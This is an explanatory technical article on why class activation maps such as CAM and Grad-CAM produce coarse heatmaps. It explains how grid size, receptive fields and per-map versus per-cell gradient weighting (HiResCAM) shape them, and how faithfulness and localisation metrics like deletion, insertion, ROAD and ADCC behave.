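# Why class activation maps are coarse, and whether finer weighting of feature maps sharpens them

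## How a class activation map is computed

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap laid over a picture. It marks the regions that an image classifier relied on when it scored the picture for one class, such as "dog" or "tumour". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The name now covers a family of methods, the best known of which is Grad-CAM, published the following year. Both the original method and Grad-CAM tend to produce soft blobs that roughly cover an object without following its outline. Researchers have since proposed dozens of refinements, many meant to sharpen the blobs, and nearly all start from the arithmetic of these two methods.

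### From image to class score

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer slides a set of filters, small blocks of numbers learned in training, over this grid. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The result is high where the patch of pixels resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The results for all positions form a new two-dimensional grid called the filter's feature map (also called a "channel" or "activation map"). Each position in a feature map is called a cell. Most networks then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

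The next layer applies its own filters to all the feature maps from the layer before, and this repeats through the depth of the network. The number of maps grows, but the grids shrink, because some layers move their filters two cells at a time and others keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. ResNet-50, a widely used network, starts with 64 feature maps and ends with 2,048, each only 7 cells by 7 (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). A cell this late in the network depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field, and the patterns are closer to object parts than to edges. Zhou and colleagues treat each late feature map as a record of where in the image one such pattern is present.

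The head is everything between the layer under study and the output. It turns the feature maps into a raw number for each class, called the class score or logit. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. CAM methods usually explain the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" also depends on the scores for "cat" and every other class.

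Grad-CAM also uses gradients. The gradient of the class score at a cell is the change in the score per unit of change in that cell, for a very small change, with all other cells held fixed. If raising one cell by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. A negative gradient means that raising the cell's value slightly would lower the score. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes the gradients for all cells in a single backward pass, about 100,000 of them for the last layer of ResNet-50. A gradient describes only small changes, so it doesn't measure how far the score would fall if the cell were set to zero.

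### The original method

CAM works on networks with a particularly simple head. The first step in that head is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. The second step is a single linear layer: for each class, it multiplies every average by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is then

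$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The formula contains only sums and multiplications, so their order does not matter. Summing over the feature maps first and over the cells second gives

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each of its cells holds that location's contribution to the score, and the average of the grid is the score itself. (Zhou and colleagues write a plain sum in place of the average, which only rescales the numbers, and they set the constant term of the linear layer to zero.)

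For example, suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each. The first has a 4 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 2 in each bottom cell and zeros on top. Both maps average 1. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and −1, the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map has 3 × 4 = 12 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −2 in each bottom cell, and these four values average 2, the same as the class score. The top left cell raised the score for "cat" and the bottom row lowered it.

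Computing the maps required a change to the network. Popular classifiers of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, ended in several fully connected layers, in which each output has its own weight for every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Classification accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet lost more than eight points before they added two convolutional layers to compensate.

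Averaging also affects what the network learns. An average rises with every part of the object that a filter finds, whereas a maximum depends only on the strongest cell. When the same group trained one of their networks with maximum pooling instead, it classified about as well but located objects less accurately.

The last step is to enlarge the small grid to the size of the image and lay it on top. This upsampling is usually bilinear, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring cell centres with values weighted by distance. It adds no information, however smooth the result looks. It also assumes that a cell in the upper left of the feature map describes the upper left of the image. This is reasonable because convolution preserves layout, but a cell's receptive field can be far larger than the patch of image that the enlarged cell covers. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that upsampling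 has no theoretical justification here, although the resulting maps perform fairly well in tests.

The maps can locate objects, even though the network is trained without boxes. To get a box from a map, Zhou and colleagues kept the region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On the ImageNet test set, with some tuning of how the boxes were picked, this failed on 37.1% of images, meaning that none of five guesses had both the correct class and a well-placed box. AlexNet trained with hand-drawn boxes failed on 34.2%.

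### Grad-CAM

Most networks lack the head that CAM needs, and rebuilding them to include it takes training time and reduces accuracy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement by deriving the weights from gradients.

1. Pass the image through the network. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, normally the last convolutional layer, and the score $S^c$ of the class to explain.
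2. Compute the gradient of $S^c$ at every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right).$$

5. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and upsample the grid to the size of the image.

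Class activation maps usually use the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most specific to object classes and its cells still correspond to positions in the image, which fully connected layers discard. *Grad-CAM* averages the gradients partly because this worked better than taking their maximum, according to a later version of the paper.

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread to those objects and localised worse. Mucsányi and colleagues find the step puzzling because the usual rescaling of a CAM heatmap already drops the negative values.

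The rescaling removes the size of the score, so the brightest spot in a heatmap marks only the highest value in that particular map. A heatmap can therefore show a clear bright spot for a class that the network has all but ruled out. In one demonstration in *Grad-CAM*, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat by tiny amounts until the network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to almost nothing, yet the heatmap for "boxer" still landed on the dog. *Grad-CAM* presents this result as robustness.

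On a network with CAM's simple head, the two methods agree. Raising one cell by a small amount raises the average of its map by a $Z$th of that amount, so the gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ at every cell of map $k$, and the average gradient is also $w^c_k / Z$. Draelos and Carin (2020) give this derivation in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and point out that rescaling removes the factor $1/Z$. In the toy case above, the Grad-CAM weights are 3/4 and −1/4, and the picture is the same except that negative values are removed. With any other head, the gradients can differ from cell to cell within one map, and averaging discards those differences.

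Grad-CAM localised objects about as well as CAM. On VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGG, its error with a single guess was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM, and CAM was slightly ahead with five guesses. Grad-CAM's advantage was that it left the network unchanged, so the network kept its full accuracy. It also works for any output that has a gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

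Most later methods keep the same skeleton. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), who review 57 papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, write the common form as

$$L^c = h\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right),$$

one number times each feature map, summed, with $h$ usually a ReLU. By their account, papers in this field differ mostly in how they arrive at $\alpha^c_k$, which layer supplies the maps, and how they test the outcome. Some of the methods that matter most for sharpness break with this form and give every cell a number of its own.

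Plain Grad-CAM is still used. Eshghi and colleagues call gradient-based methods the reference point for most CAM research, and they excluded studies that merely apply Grad-CAM so that their review would not become a survey of applications. *STARLINC* (2026), a system for removing satellite trails from astronomical images, computes a Grad-CAM heatmap from a classifier that only detects whether a trail is present, then feeds this rough location to a second network that traces the trail.

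### Faithfulness and localisation

People judge a heatmap by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network used for its output, and by its localisation, which is how well it overlaps the object that people have marked in the image. The two are easy to confuse because a heatmap that does well on one often does well on the other.

A heatmap's faithfulness to the classifier can conflict with accurate localisation, as it can for trains. Photographs of trains nearly always show tracks as well, and a network that receives only the label "train" for the whole picture cannot separate the two. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, give this as a typical failure, along with snowmobiles and snow. If a network does recognise trains by their tracks, a heatmap that highlights the tracks is faithful but localises badly,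 because the annotators' box is around the train. A heatmap confined to the train would score well on localisation but would mislead anyone trying to find out how the classifier works.

Kolesnikov and Lampert improved localisation without changing the network. For each class, they sorted the network's internal responses into a few clusters, asked a person to mark the clusters that showed something other than the object, and deleted the matching regions from the CAM heatmap. They found such a cluster in 182 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Localisation accuracy rose from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. Because the classifier was unchanged, any use it made of water and snow continued, but the edited heatmaps no longer showed it. Better localisation is therefore not evidence of greater faithfulness, and tests of heatmaps have to measure the two separately.

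A heatmap that misses the expected object may be useful to someone checking a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

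A blurry heatmap was enough to reveal that problem because a face fills much of a portrait, but small targets are harder. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps of X-rays with tumour outlines drawn by experts. A third of the annotated tumours in their training images covered about 0.3% of the picture or less. They scored the overlap as the area shared by the heatmap and the outline, divided by the total area that either one covers, so a perfect match scores 1. The average was about 0.09 for two of their networks and 0.07 for the third.

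The scoring partly explains this poor result. The study counted the top 15% of each heatmap as the highlighted region. If that means 15% of the pixels, a tumour covering 0.3% of the picture cannot score above roughly 0.02, however well the region is placed. Jones Ortega and colleagues also stress that overlap with a tumour does not establish faithfulness. But when the highlighted patch is many times larger than the tumour, a radiologist still cannot tell whether the network responded to the tumour or to the healthy bone beside it.

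The same problem arises in wildlife surveys. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska, where the animals are small and lie among dark rocks and ice. They used HiResCAM and LayerCAM, two later relatives of Grad-CAM, because these offer finer spatial detail. For one false detection, the heatmaps fell directly on a patch of black ice, which suggested adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training data.

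## Two limits on detail: the size of the grid and the single weight

A heatmap can blur a small tumour or seal for two reasons. The layer that supplies the feature maps may have too few cells to tell the target from its surroundings, which only a larger grid can fix. Or it may have enough cells, but Grad-CAM gives every cell in a feature map the same weight, so the heatmap includes places that had no effect on the class score. Only finer weights can fix this. Papers on sharper heatmaps often don't distinguish between these problems. In many common networks, finer gradient weights in the last layer don't change the heatmap.

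### How much of the image a cell covers

The number of cells in the final grid depends on each layer's stride, which is the number of cells its filter moves at each step. In the ResNet code that Mucsányi and colleagues print, a stride of 2 halves the grid's width and height five times. For an image 224 pixels wide, a typical input size, the first convolution leaves 112 cells across and a pooling layer leaves 56. Three of the four later stages halve the width again, to 28, 14 and 7.

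Multiplying the strides gives the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, here 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated this distance for twelve networks, from AlexNet to late versions of Inception, and got 32 for each.

Each of the 49 cells therefore stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. A heatmap from this layer has only 49 values, however the feature maps are weighted. A spot 5 pixels wide and a spot 30 pixels wide can both come out as one bright cell. Bilinear upsampling then turns that cell into a blob 64 pixels wide, because its value fades to zero only at the centres of the neighbouring cells. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist judging whether the border of a mole is irregular,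 for whom a heatmap that marks only the mole's general area is no use.

Some networks have a slightly larger but still coarse grid. Grad-CAM normally takes VGG-16's feature maps just before the last pooling layer, where they have 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to train a network that outlines objects, the network missed the thin bicycles in one picture, and they suspect the 14 × 14 grid was the cause. Their heatmap for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat but could not show whether the stripes mattered.

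To show the stripes, they multiplied the enlarged heatmap by a second map, made from gradients at individual pixels. The second map adds detail that the grid lacks, but this detail may have little to do with the classifier. Draelos and Carin cite earlier research in which such combined maps still looked convincing after the researchers randomised the network's parameters.

The original CAM experiments include a fairly direct test of grid size. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of GoogLeNet, which already ended in global average pooling and one linear layer. The original version has a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. To make the other, they removed the last few layers, which left a 14 × 14 grid, then added one new convolutional layer and trained the network further.

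The altered network was worse at naming objects, with a wrong first guess for 35.0% of the validation images against 31.9% for the original. But when the guess also needed a well-placed box, the altered network failed on 56.4% of images and the original on 60.1%. With five guesses the gap was wider, at 43.0% against 49.3%. CAM weighted the feature maps in the same way in both networks, so a difference in weighting cannot explain the result. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the grid. Cutting and retraining layers changes other things too, but it is hard to see why else a worse classifier would place better boxes.

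Smaller images make the problem worse. *MalariAI* (2026) describes a system that classifies malaria parasites in blood smears from 64 × 64 pixel crops, so the last layer has only about 2 × 2 cells. Its developers measured the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside a tight box around the parasite. Heatmaps from the last layer scored no better than a uniform heatmap, whose score would equal the share of the crop that the box covered.

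The developers then tried four other layers of the same trained network. Only one, which had a 4 × 4 grid, beat chance by more than a trivial margin. The layer one block earlier did not, although its grid was also 4 × 4. So the larger grids of earlier layers help only if the layers' patterns are specific enough to the class.

### What a cell depends on

A 7 × 7 heatmap looks like a mosaic in which each tile describes the pixels beneath it, but a cell's receptive field is much larger than its tile. Araujo and colleagues derive the width of the receptive field for a network whose layers follow one another in a single chain:

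$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\, d_l .$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $d_l$ is the distance in pixels between the cells that the filter covers. ResNets have shortcuts that skip layers, so the total width is calculated along the longest chain of layers. The first filter in ResNet-50 is 7 pixels wide. The pooling layer after it covers three cells 2 pixels apart, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. Late in the network the cells are 32 pixels apart, and each three-cell-wide filter adds another 64 pixels.

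Each cell in ResNet-50's last grid has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. The figure is 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 1,027 for the deeper ResNet-101. Given the offsets that Araujo and colleagues list, every pixel of the image can affect every cell in ResNet-50's last grid, including the cells in the corners.

These widths are outer limits, and most of the influence comes from near the centre. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the routes from each pixel to a given cell in the final layer. With a single row of pixels and four layers of filters, each two cells wide, five pixels can affect that cell, and they have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes to it. As layers are added, this pattern approaches a bell curve. The outer limit grows in proportion to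 the number of layers, but the width of the bell grows only with the square root of that number, so the influential part takes up a shrinking share of the receptive field as a network gets deeper.

Luo and colleagues also measured this in trained networks, by computing the gradient of one central output cell with respect to every pixel. In one, a ResNet that labels street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with appreciable influence was only about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. This gives some support to the practice of laying each cell over the pixels around its centre. But the cells in that network lie 16 pixels apart, so even the influential region is more than nine cells wide. A cell may be bright because of something several cells away, so the edge of a bright area in a heatmap is uncertain too.

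Mucsányi and colleagues add that nothing in a classifier's training ties a cell to the pixels beneath it. Networks that label every pixel are trained with a label for each location, which pushes each cell to describe its own surroundings, but a classifier is trained with only one label for the whole picture. They also show that the assumption that a cell describes the pixels beneath it visibly fails in DeepLab, a pixel-labelling network. DeepLab's filters have gaps between the cells they read, so its receptive fields resemble a checkerboard. A CAM heatmap computed from it also shows a checkerboard, even when the object is in one place.

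*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) provides some evidence that the spill matters in ordinary classifiers. In a network with CAM's simple head, applying the final linear layer to each cell separately gives a class prediction for every cell. Karjauv did this for ImageNet photographs and looked at the cells entirely outside the boxes around the labelled objects. With EfficientNet, a convolutional network, at least one of these outside cells predicted the object's class in 55.3% of the pictures. After Karjauv covered the objects, the figure fell to 24.6%, so in many pictures the outside cells had probably responded to the object itself.

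The same test on ResNet-50 gave a much smaller drop, from 34.5% to 28.7%, which suggests that its outside cells responded mostly to the background. Covering an object also makes the picture unnatural, and for some classes the background predictions of convolutional networks became more common. The amount of spill seems to vary a lot between networks, so the size of the receptive field alone is a poor guide to how far off a particular heatmap is.

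### What a single weight cannot do

Grad-CAM's other limitation, which applies whatever the number of cells, is that it multiplies each feature map by a single number. This can strengthen or weaken the whole map, and a negative number also flips the sign of every cell, but the pattern inside the map stays the same. If one cell's value is twice its neighbour's before weighting, it is still twice as large afterwards, even if that cell has no effect on the head's output. Draelos and Carin trace Grad-CAM's errors to this weighting step.

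A small example shows the effect. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, and the head is one fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell and no constant term. Write $W^1$ and $W^2$ for the weights that the head gives to the cells of the two maps:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

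The first filter detects its pattern in both left cells, but the head uses only the upper one. The second filter detects its pattern in both right cells, where the upper cell raises the class score and the lower cell reduces it. A head could learn weights like these if a pattern's meaning depended on whether it was at the top or bottom of a picture. The class score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

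Because the score is a plain weighted sum, the gradient at each cell equals the head's weight for that cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each map. The first map gets (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 and the second gets (0 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so the heatmap is

$$0.25\,A^1 + 0\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The alternative is to skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient. With $\odot$ for multiplication cell by cell, this gives

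$$W^1\odot A^1 + W^2\odot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

These four values add up to 4, the class score, and each is exactly what its location contributed. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM uses this product as its heatmap.

Grad-CAM's heatmap is wrong in three of the four cells, even allowing for scale. The head multiplies the bottom-left cell by zero, yet the heatmap shows it as bright as the top-left cell. If the bottom-left activation rose from 4 to 400, the score would still be 4, but Grad-CAM's value there would rise from 1 to 100. The two right-hand cells are equally dark, although the top one added 2 to the score and the bottom one subtracted 2.

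Choosing the single weights more cleverly would not help. Whatever numbers $a$ and $b$ multiply the two maps, the result is

$$a\,A^1+b\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4a&2b\\4a&2b\end{pmatrix},$$

and its top and bottom rows are always the same. The true contributions differ between the rows, so no pair of single weights can reproduce them. Researchers have looked for this kind of error in real networks by hiding a region of the image from the classifier.

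The cell-by-cell product has four cells, like Grad-CAM's heatmap. It assigns the score to the right cells but cannot show anything smaller than a cell.

### Why the difference disappears under average pooling

Grad-CAM went wrong in the example because the head treated the same pattern differently in different places. A head that starts with global average pooling cannot do that, since it receives only the average of each feature map. Write $m_k$ for the average of map $k$, with $K$ maps in all, and let $g$ be everything that comes after the pooling:

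$$m_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij},\qquad S^c=g(m_1,\dots,m_K).$$

As with CAM's simple head, a cell affects the score only through its map's average, in which it counts for a $Z$th. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_k}\cdot\frac{1}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $i$ or $j$, which means that the gradient is the same at every cell of the map. Averaging $Z$ equal numbers returns the same number. Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha^c_k$ therefore equals the gradient at each cell, and for every location

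$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

The two heatmaps are identical, even before rescaling.

For example, suppose a pooled head with weights 3 and 1 takes the two feature maps above as input. Their averages are 2 and 1, so the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The gradient is 0.75 at every cell of the first map and 0.25 at every cell of the second. With or without averaging the gradients, the heatmap has 3 in both left cells and 0.5 in both right cells, which add up to 7. The top and bottom rows are again the same, but here that is correct because the pooled head counts a pattern equally wherever it appears.

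Draelos and Carin prove this equality for a single linear layer after the pooling, but it also holds when the head is nonlinear. More layers after the pooling would change $\partial g/\partial m_k$, but it would still be the same for every cell.

The effect of using a single weight per feature map depends on the type of pooling. As *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) explains, average pooling sends the same gradient to every location, while maximum pooling sends it only to the cell with the largest value. With maximum pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM would average that one gradient with all the zeros and apply the result to the whole feature map. Its heatmap would be the same as if the network had used average pooling with the same weights, although only one cell per map affected the score. The cell-by-cell product would keep only those cells.

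The proof also applies only to the maps that go directly into the pooling. In earlier layers, further convolutions lie between the cells and the average, so the gradients generally vary from cell to cell. Even if the maps are taken just before a final ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU sets a negative value to zero, and the two heatmaps can differ slightly. Some methods first alter the gradients, for example by dropping the negative ones. This can change the heatmap, but under average pooling every cell in a map still gets the same weight.

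Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with a pooled linear head. AlexNet and VGG don't have one. In VGG-16, the last pooling layer leaves 512 maps of 7 × 7 cells, and the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each of these 25,088 values. That layer can therefore respond to a pattern at the top of the image and ignore the same pattern at the bottom. The gradients also vary across each map because the pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each block of 2 × 2 cells, so at most about a quarter of the cells in the 14 × 14 maps that Grad-CAM normally uses have a nonzero gradient.

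Per-location weights can make a real difference in VGG. But the products of these weights and the activations are no longer guaranteed to be exact shares of the score, because the feature maps then pass through several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them.

### Claims of sharper heatmaps

On a standard ResNet, per-location gradient weights cannot sharpen the last-layer heatmap unless something else also changes, such as the layer, the treatment of the gradients or the head. For their comparison on photographs, Draelos and Carin changed the heads of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 by removing the global average pooling and adding a new convolutional layer and a fully connected layer. They explain that the methods would otherwise have given the same heatmaps. Their experiments therefore apply to networks with that kind of head, not to standard ResNets and DenseNets.

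The effect of the head is easy to confuse with that of the grid. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tests ways of converting malware into images for a classifier. Its Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for the MobileNetV2 network looked strikingly similar. The study attributes this to the small 7 × 7 final grid, citing Draelos and Carin.

Their proof, however, depends on the pooling and holds for a grid of any size. A small grid does not make the methods agree, since they disagree on a 2 × 2 grid in the worked example. The heatmaps more likely matched because MobileNetV2 normally has global average pooling after its last feature maps. If the study kept that design, they would have matched on a 100 × 100 grid as well. The study has better grounds for expecting larger differences at intermediate layers, but mainly because the gradients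 vary there.

HiResCAM, short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, preserves differences between cells that averaging would erase, but it doesn't add cells. If the layer has 7 × 7 cells, so does HiResCAM's heatmap, and upsampling enlarges it in the same way as Grad-CAM's. The name can mislead readers into expecting a finer grid. *Through the Static* (2025), another study of malware images, describes the heatmaps as high-resolution and credits the method with preserving fine-grained detail.

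You can't always tell whether per-location weights matter just from knowing which network produced the feature maps. In *On Thin Ice*, the harbour seal study, Zhou and colleagues chose HiResCAM and LayerCAM for their finer detail. They took the feature maps from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into feature maps. In an ordinary ResNet classifier, per-location gradient weights would make no difference at that stage.

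Unlike an ordinary classifier, their detector, Faster R-CNN, proposes boxes and then classifies the contents of each one. The score for a single seal depends mainly on the cells in and around its box, so the gradients vary across the grid. A single weight would average these gradients with those from the rest of the photograph, and the map could highlight a similar-looking rock far from the seal. Per-location weights can prevent that, but a seal smaller than one cell still appears as a blob.

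## How faithfulness and localisation are measured

Papers on finer weighting usually support their claims with scores from standard tests, because a sharper heatmap is not always a better one. Faithfulness tests alter the image and record how the classifier's output changes. Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn box or outline. Some of these tests favour either coarse or fine heatmaps, regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

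### Deletion and insertion

The most common faithfulness tests are two perturbation tests, deletion and insertion. Later papers mostly follow the version that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko set out in *RISE* (2018). Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
2. Set the next few pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability that the network gives to the class.
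3. Repeat until the whole image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the heatmap is faithful, the network loses the pixels it relied on first, so the probability collapses early and the area is small. Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$ given image $x$, $x_{-q}$ for the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels, and $x_{+q}$ for the blurred image with that fraction restored:

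$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{-q})\,dq,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{+q})\,dq.$$

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion. RISE, which builds a heatmap by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times, did better on both, scoring 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion.

The results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. If the test restores an oval patch on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges around the restored pixels. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

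Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, started insertion from a black image instead, and RISE scored only 0.554 on ResNet-50. Other details of the two experiments may differ too, but a gap of 0.17 for the same method is far larger than the usual gap between rival methods. Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation in this field fragmented, and their review compares numbers only where papers used compatible tests.

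A half-erased photograph is also unlike the network's training images. The probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unusual, and the curve can't distinguish the two. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that, because of this effect, poor heatmaps often rank above better ones. *Poly-CAM* (2022) acknowledges the problem and recommends visual inspection of the heatmaps as the final standard. That is a weak safeguard, since a viewer can judge whether a heatmap looks plausible but not whether it matches the network's computation.

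Another, smaller mismatch is that deletion and insertion track the probability, whereas CAM heatmaps usually explain the class score. Removing a pixel that supports "cat" can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the score for "dog".

### ROAD

The shape of the erased region can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the heatmap is good, the test erases the object and leaves a hole on the same side. A network trained on the erased pictures can then use the position of the hole to tell which side the object was on.

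This matters because some earlier tests retrained the network on erased pictures, to avoid testing it on images unlike any it had seen in training. Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the shapes of the erased regions, with no image content, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

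The ROAD (Remove and Debias) test fills in removed pixels with plausible values. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because some of those neighbours are also missing, the program solves for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise. The network needs no retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

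To check consistency, Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and no retraining, and 0.58 with the new fill. All eight methods compute heatmaps from gradients at individual pixels, so the result is weaker evidence about CAM methods, which produce broad blobs.

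Domeniconi and colleagues combine the two removal orders into one number:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(p_c(x^{\text{least}}_{-q})-p_c(x^{\text{most}}_{-q})\Big),\qquad K=\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}.$$

Here $x^{\text{least}}_{-q}$ is the image after the least relevant fraction $q$ of pixels has been filled in, and $x^{\text{most}}_{-q}$ is the same for the most relevant fraction. A high score means that the network's prediction depends much more on the pixels that are bright in the heatmap than on the dark ones.

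ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a heatmap to the power of 1/8, which brightens faint areas but keeps the order, and the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Deletion and insertion also depend only on the ranking, so all three metrics give the same score to a tight spot with a faint halo and to a broad glow if the pixels rank the same.

The choice of fractions further limits the detail ROAD can measure. The smallest step removes 20% of the picture, or about ten cells on a 7 × 7 grid. If a tumour covers 0.3% of an X-ray, this step will remove it whether the heatmap traces it or puts a blob over it. ROAD scores with these fractions can't reflect the greater precision of the traced heatmap, although smaller fractions could.

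### Average Drop and ADCC

Average Drop uses the heatmap's values as well as their order. It multiplies the image by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, so that dark areas of the heatmap black out the picture. With $H$ for the heatmap, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the drop for one image is

$$\text{AD}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;p_c(x)-p_c(x\odot H)\big)}{p_c(x)}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 0.25. Lower is better, and the final score is the average over many images. (Domeniconi and colleagues print the masked probability in the denominator, but only the original probability guarantees a value between 0 and 1.)

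This measure is flawed because it favours broad heatmaps. Showing the network more of the picture rarely worsens the score, and a heatmap with a value of 1 everywhere gets a perfect score.

ADCC, a composite score, tries to fix this by adding two more measures. Complexity is the average value of the heatmap, so a heatmap that lights up everything scores badly. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap, which the same method computes from the masked image. ADCC takes the harmonic mean, which is low if any of its parts is low:

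$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{AD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Domeniconi and colleagues found that a trivial heatmap gets Average Drop and ADCC scores comparable to those of real CAM methods. The heatmap has a value of 0.5 at every pixel except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks.

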